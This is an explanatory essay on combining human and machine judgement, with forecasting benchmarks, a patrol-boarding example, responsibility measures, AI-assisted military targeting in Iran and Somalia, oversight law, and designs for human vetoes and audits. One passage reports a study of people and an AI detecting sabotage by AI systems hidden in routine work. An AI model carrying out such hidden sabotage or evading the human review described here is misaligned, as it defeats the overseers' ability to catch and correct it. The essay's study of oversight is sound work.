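SAGE's models mostly extrapolated from past numbers, such as petrol prices. Language models can read the news and attempt almost any question. In 2023 GPT-4 did not do significantly better in a live tournament than answering 50% every time, but a year later researchers could not distinguish the accuracy of 12 combined models from that of a crowd of 925 people. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which reviews this work, gives ForecastBench Brier scores of 0.096 for superforecasters (people with exceptional records) and about 0.121 for the public, and puts leading models close to the public. Those scores appear to come from the benchmark's early rounds, so they are weak evidence about current models.

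*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a projection that language models would match superforecasters on ForecastBench around late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), by researchers at the forecasting company Mantic, concludes that the top systems are close to skilled people on tournament-style questions. The first claim is only a projection, and Mantic has an interest in its own conclusion. But the gap is now small enough that a designer can't assume a skilled analyst will beat the machine.

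Whether a mixture does better depends on how much the forecasts differ. The squared error of a simple average equals the members' average squared error minus a term that grows with their disagreement. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 0.9, another gives it 0.5, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The average forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09, which is 0.04 below that average because the two disagreed, but still above the better forecaster's 0.01.

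Over many questions, an equal average beats the better forecaster only if the diversity term exceeds half the difference between the two scores. With scores of 0.096 and 0.121, the two forecasts would typically have to differ by more than 22 percentage points. Giving the weaker forecaster less weight reduces the difference required.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that a weaker forecaster whose errors are uncorrelated with the others' can add more than a stronger one who repeats what the others already know. In an experiment it describes, AI assistance improved people's forecasts even when the researchers told the assistant to be overconfident. This again shows only that people did better with assistance than alone.

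*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from a tournament to predict which new ventures would do well. The best single forecaster was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Combining its forecasts with those of the best human expert made the results worse, as did adding other models or everyone else in the tournament. The researchers combined the forecasts with simple rules after everyone had finished. A method that learned how much weight to give each forecaster might have done better, and the result doesn't rule out gains when people and AI work together during the task.

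### Rare, new and deceptive cases

A common reply to such results is that people are needed to handle cases the machine has never seen. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

An average score would hardly show this benefit. Suppose 20 of 1,000 vessels use a new trick to look honest. The machine classifies 931 of the 980 ordinary vessels correctly but only five of the 20 deceptive ones, for an overall accuracy of 93.6%. If an observer judged only those 20 and got 14 right, overall accuracy would rise to 94.5%. The increase is less than one percentage point, but the number of undetected deceptive vessels would fall from 15 to six.

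There is little evidence that people help most in such cases. Benjamin and colleagues argue that machine forecasts suit rare events poorly because there is little past data, but they offer this as a reason for building SAGE, not as a finding. The argument is also weaker against language models, which don't need a long series of numbers for each question. In the photograph experiment, Steyvers and colleagues found that person-machine pairs had their largest advantage over other pairs when the pictures were most distorted. This gives the claim some support, but random distortion is different from someone trying to mislead.

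Xu and colleagues tested people and an AI on three sets of questions about deception, one of which was about spotting sabotage by AI systems. People did slightly better on one set, with 50 of 60 answers correct to the AI's 49, but across all three sets the AI got 135 of 184 right and people got 121. People were better at recognising everyday fraud and manipulation, while the AI was better at finding technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. A system could in principle use both strengths, but on these questions confidence was no better than chance at showing which answers were right.

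Because such cases are rare, the patrol should stage them with cooperating boats, as it does to check the observer's error rates. People who did not help build the system should invent the tricks. If the observer is right on 14 of 20 such runs and the machine on five, the difference is unlikely to be luck. Some tricks should target the observer instead of the radar, since smugglers who know a person is watching will try to fool that person too.

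To test the combination on new cases that involve no deception, the patrol should keep a whole route or season out of the data it uses to set the weights. A random selection of past vessels would mostly resemble those the system already knows. The patrol should also keep the results for ordinary, new and deceptive vessels separate, because an observer who adds nothing on ordinary vessels may be the main protection on the other two groups.

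## Keeping human authority over the decision

An observer's error rates determine how far their report should move the probability, but not whether the observer may stop a boarding. Suppose several sensors have raised the probability that a vessel is smuggling to 0.98, and the patrol boards at 0.90 or above. An observer with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2 says "no". This multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, from 49 to 12.25, so the fused probability is 0.92 and the patrol still boards.

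The calculation is correct, but the observer may have objected for a reason that a "no" can't express, such as a name on the hull that differs from the one in the file, or children on deck. The observer needs a veto to stop the boarding.

Giving the observer's reports more weight would not reliably have the same effect. To bring 0.98 below 0.90, the "no" would need a weight of at least 1.22 on the log-odds scale. That weight would exaggerate the observer's reports on every other vessel, and it would still be too small if the sensors reached 0.99. It would also be a mistake to take away someone's authority because their reports carry little weight. Reports from a new observer with no record have a likelihood ratio of 1, but that observer may be the only person who can see the deck.

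The 0.98 may also be slightly wrong. If only 97% of the vessels with that score are smuggling, the observer's "no" should lower the probability to 0.89, and the patrol should not board. The patrol would need to search about 1,400 vessels with that score to tell 97% from 98% reliably. It will seldom have searched that many, so it can't rely on the threshold alone to decide when an objection should count.

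### Measuring the human share of a decision

After a bad outcome, investigators want to know how much of the decision was the person's. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes a way to calculate this for a single event. The method compares the probabilities a rational person would reach from the machine's information alone, from their own observation alone, and from both.

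human share = distance from "both" to "machine alone" / (distance from "both" to "machine alone" + distance from "both" to "person alone")

The distance measure is Jensen-Shannon, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. The human share ranges from 0, when the person's observation adds nothing to the machine's information, to 1, when the machine's information adds nothing to the person's observation.

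In one worked example, 20% of objects are signals, which the person should accept, and the rest are noise. The system detects 69% of signals and wrongly reports 7% of noise objects as signals. It reports one object as a signal, but the person sees something about 30 times as likely to appear if the object is noise than if it is a signal, and rejects it.

| Information used | Probability of a signal |
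|---|---|
| Base rate alone | 0.20 |
| System's report | 0.72 |
| Person's observation | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.08 |

The combined probability is 0.16 away from the person's estimate and 0.58 away from the machine's, so the human share is 79%, even though the person is generally less accurate than the machine.

The object turned out to be a signal. An investigator might conclude that the person was 79% to blame, but Douer and Meyer measure separately whether the decision was reasonable, by comparing the expected payoff of the chosen action with that of the best available action. A correct decision was worth 10, a false alarm −10 and a missed signal −20. With a 0.08 probability that the object was a signal, the expected payoff was 7.6 for rejecting it and −8.4 for accepting it. Rejecting it was therefore entirely reasonable, although it would be wrong 8% of the time.

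The same method gives the patrol's observer a share of about 12% when they say "no" and the machine's estimate is 0.98. That share measures only how much information the observer contributed. A watch officer who could have vetoed the boarding but chose not to still had complete control over whether it happened.

The calculation depends on strong assumptions. The person and the machine must observe different, uncorrelated properties, and the investigator must know the error rates of both. The numerical example also assumes that signals and noise follow normal distributions with the same spread. Above all, nobody can observe what the person actually thought, so the formula uses the probabilities a rational person would have reached. It would give the same 79% even if the person had rejected the object out of boredom.

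Another weakness of the measure of reasonableness is that it depends on the units of the payoffs. It divides the exponential of the chosen action's expected payoff by the exponential of the best action's. In the worked case, accepting the object scores almost 0. Dividing every payoff by 10 leaves the best action unchanged but raises that score to 0.20. An investigator should therefore report the expected payoffs themselves and treat the score as a rough guide.

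### Human review in the operations against Iran

Evidence is harder to separate from authority in military targeting because the same analysts often supply the evidence and review the proposed targets. They label what appears in drone video, and their labels help the software propose targets. They or their colleagues then check the proposals. An analyst who wrongly labelled a lorry as a missile launcher may see that label again in the software's recommendation and take it as confirmation.

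The main American system began as Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in images and video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. Its Maven Smart System now combines data from drones, satellites, radar and text on one screen. The Pentagon made it a "program of record" in March 2026, which gives it long-term status.

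In early 2026, US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Maven helped identify and prioritise targets, and Anthropic's Claude served as an additional reasoning layer. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that AI had shortened processes from hours or days to seconds.

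These figures describe speed and volume. To judge the human review, an auditor would need to know how many proposed targets people rejected, how long they spent on each, and what they saw first. In an analysis quoted by Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote that commanders and operators should generally verify AI-generated targets independently. It warned that in practice they may defer to the machine, a risk known as automation bias. The warning does not measure how often this happened in Iran.

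In remarks broadcast in March 2026 in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. At 12 hours a day, that person would have had about five minutes per target. But Sankar was promoting his company's product, and his figures imply that output per person rose more than a thousandfold. They are also about planning, so they don't show how long anyone spent checking a target before a strike.

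The same programme reported that the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role in a strike on an Iranian girls' school that killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The answer would affect how such systems should be designed as well as who is to blame. If Maven proposed the school as a target, investigators need to know whether a reviewer could have recognised the error. A better check on machine recommendations would not have prevented the strike if people chose the school without the software.

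### The Airwars study of Somalia

Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties, has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026) used Airwars's records to compare the two years before Project Maven reached Somalia with the two years after. The arrival date, December 2017, comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. The Intercept published the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises its figures.

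| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they are weak evidence that AI made individual strikes more dangerous. Minimum deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, the larger number of strikes would still have killed about 60 people, so the increase in strikes accounts for roughly two-thirds of the extra deaths. The difference between 1 in 7 and just over 1 in 5 could also be chance, because there were only 64 strikes in the first period.

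However, Maven was meant to find more targets and speed up targeting, so it may have contributed to the increase in strikes. An analysis of deaths per strike alone would miss this.

Other changes happened at about the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. This removed a requirement of near certainty before a strike. The "before" period therefore includes about nine months under looser rules. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths without a change in the quality of the machine's detections or the analysts' reports.

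Palantir responded that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. The article included no response from the Pentagon, which rarely discloses whether a strike used AI.

Even with that information, the study could not measure how reliable the analysts were. It counts strikes, so it leaves out possible targets that analysts rejected. To calculate a false-alarm rate, we would need to know how many harmless people and vehicles the analysts considered and how many of those they called targets. We would also need each analyst's judgement before and after seeing the machine's output.

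There is also no agreed record of what happened. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived count that covers the campaign since 2007, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions. US forces had confirmed five. The same analyst would look far more accurate when scored against the official figure than against Airwars' estimate.

A case from Syria shows why a detector's measured accuracy can mislead. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and his two friends, who both died, were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

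If Barakat's account is right, the machine correctly found a vehicle and the error was to treat it as hostile. The detection would count as a success in a test of vehicle detection. The commander had the authority to wait, and he needed to know how much more likely such a vehicle was to belong to fighters than to farm workers, which is a different likelihood ratio.

### What the rules require, and of whom

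Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on public cameras, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for police and border agencies.

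None of this applies to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A navy's fusion system would therefore be exempt, while a similar one on a police or customs boat might count as high-risk. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as law enforcement and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

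The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not set a minimum review time or give each analyst a veto.

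Software that recommends targets to people, who then order a strike with some other weapon, falls largely outside these rules. International law may have the same gap. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the definition in UN talks on autonomous weapons covers only systems that both select and strike a target, which would exclude Maven. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson, says that no US rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm.

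ODNI published AI ethics principles for American intelligence agencies in 2020. They call for human judgement to temper the technology's recommendations, especially when an action could deprive people of constitutional rights. Like the directive, they leave the agency to decide what this means for a particular system. A UK government concept note from May 2024, a non-binding discussion paper, argues that a human overseer needs to understand how the machine reached its decision. It also acknowledges that it is unclear who is responsible for an AI model's errors.

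The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, has said people will continue to make the important decisions. But the agency has used AI to produce an intelligence report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The two are compatible if the report is only evidence for the people making those decisions. In that case, a fusion system that receives such a report must record that a machine wrote it. Otherwise, the system may apply an analyst's error rates to a document no analyst has judged.

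Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as the delegation of decision-makers' "senses and sense-making" in *AI and expertise*, a 2026 article from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. A minister can't watch a foreign missile site, so intelligence officers collect the information and interpret it. On this definition, the minister has delegated finding out what is true, but not deciding what to do about it. The patrol can delegate to its software in the same way, provided it states explicitly whether the software may also start a boarding.

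### Designs that protect a person's authority

| Design | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate veto | A person can stop an action at any probability | It can delay or prevent the right action |
| Second reviewer who supplied no evidence | Someone who has no earlier answer to defend | It requires more staff |
| Minimum review time | Protection against instant approval | It can't make anyone look carefully |
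| Log of reports and weights | A way to reconstruct the decision | It helps only after the event |
| Audit of overrides | Evidence on whether vetoes and approvals are sound | Outcomes are often unknown |

The veto needs a control separate from the form on which the observer reports "yes" or "no". When someone uses it, the system should stop the boarding and leave the probability at 0.92. If the system set the probability to 0, the archive might record a smuggler as an honest vessel. The person should give a brief reason, but the stop should take effect before they start typing.

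A veto protects only against actions, not omissions. The Cipher Brief describes National Security Agency software that helps analysts sort through millions of intercepted messages and concentrate on the relevant fraction. If the software discards a warning, a person has nothing to veto. The patrol's observer should therefore be able to refer a vessel to the watch officer even when it scores low.

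The second reviewer should not have contributed to the probability. Suppose an observer wrongly reported 20 honest vessels as smugglers and then reviews those reports. If they repeat their first answer 90% of the time, they will catch only two of the mistakes. An independent colleague with the same error rates would catch 16. The colleague would also wrongly reject 16 of the 80 smugglers that the observer had correctly reported, while the observer would reject only eight. A second reviewer is therefore most useful when acting wrongly does much more harm than failing to act.

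A minimum review time gives that reviewer a chance to do the job. Edmondson argues in *Judgment Under tempo*, another article from the CIA's centre, that speed can damage judgement without causing an obvious mistake. Platforms that reward speed can make it harder for analysts to understand a problem deeply or hold back from a conclusion. Reviewing 1,000 targets a day for 30 minutes each would take 500 hours, or about 42 reviewers on 12-hour shifts. At five minutes each, seven reviewers would be enough. A commander who has only seven reviewers and wants half an hour for each target must strike fewer targets.

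Logs would have helped in the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was killed in western Iraq in February 2024, on a night when US forces carried out 85 air strikes. Press.lv's *Проект Maven* (in Russian) reports that a military representative later said Maven's algorithms had helped to select targets. But the military said it could not determine whether AI had been used in the strike that killed him. Without logs, nobody can establish whether a person overruled the machine, followed it or never saw its output.

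Besides the observer's reports and what was on their screen, the patrol's log should include the error rates and weights in use, the probability before and after each report, who approved the boarding and whether anyone objected. The Cipher Brief has published a similar proposal for intelligence analysis, in which an auditable log of the analyst's work replaces the finished report as the main product. It points out that the alternative hypotheses an analyst considered usually don't accompany the finished report. With such a log, an auditor can remove one report and recalculate the probability to see whether that report changed the decision.

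### Auditing overrides

An audit should begin with how much harm each kind of mistake causes. A patrol that boards only at 0.90 or above treats boarding an honest vessel as nine times as harmful as letting a smuggler go. On that scale, vetoes do more good than harm if more than 10% of the vetoed vessels are honest. Suppose an officer vetoes 100 boardings, and later port inspections find 20 honest vessels and 80 smugglers. The vetoes prevented 20 × 9 = 180 units of harm and caused 80. A manager who looked only at the success rate would see that the officer was wrong 80% of the time and might take the veto away.

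The auditor should also examine approvals, since an officer who never objects may be approving everything automatically. For people who work with a system repeatedly, another measure from Douer and Meyer can help. It is the share of the uncertainty about the final actions that remains once we know everything the system observed and recommended. If an officer always follows the system, this share is 0, even if the officer formally approved every action.

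But a high share does not show that the officer is using good judgement. Suppose the system recommends boarding half of all vessels, and the officer reverses one recommendation in ten at random. The officer's share is 47%, although the reversals contain no information. The measure also assumes that people's behaviour is stable, so it can mislead if they are learning or getting tired. The auditor should use it to find officers who never intervene, and use outcomes to judge those who do.

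When an officer vetoes a boarding, the patrol often doesn't learn what it would have found. Following a sample of vetoed vessels to port would help. The patrol can also add a few staged files with a known error, such as a photograph of the wrong boat, and count how many the officer catches. These tests must stop before they could trigger a real boarding.

### The case against vetoes

The main argument against a veto is that people will use it wrongly. Suppose 1,000 vessels are each correctly assigned a 0.98 probability of smuggling, so 980 are smuggling and 20 are honest. The observer says "no" to 196 of the smugglers and 16 of the honest vessels. If every "no" stopped a boarding, the patrol would miss 196 smugglers to spare 16 honest crews. Even if a mistaken boarding were nine times as harmful as a miss, these vetoes would do more harm than good. In the medical studies described earlier,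 doctors likewise often overruled an AI system that was right.

This is a strong argument against treating every "no" as a veto. It is weaker against a veto for reasons the probability leaves out, such as a wrong hull number or a legal restriction. The count also depends on the system's 0.98 being correct, and a shared sensor fault or a false track could make it wrong for many vessels at once. In those cases, the observer's ordinary error rates are a poor guide to whether the objection is right.

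The other serious objection is delay, since a vessel may escape while two people discuss a hull number. According to The Washington Institute, a US commander said AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to aircrews during the Iran operations from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Requiring a person to approve each warning could have endangered those crews, and a false warning does much less harm than a mistaken strike.

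The patrol can reduce delay by making a veto temporary. An objection could stop the boarding for ten minutes while the patrol keeps following the vessel, after which the commander must confirm the veto or overrule it in writing. For actions that allow no time for review, such as firing at an incoming missile, people have to exercise their authority beforehand by limiting where, when and against what the system may act. Before firing on a crewed vessel, the system should wait for a person's approval and not treat silence as consent, because waiting may let a smuggler escape but a mistaken shot can't be undone.
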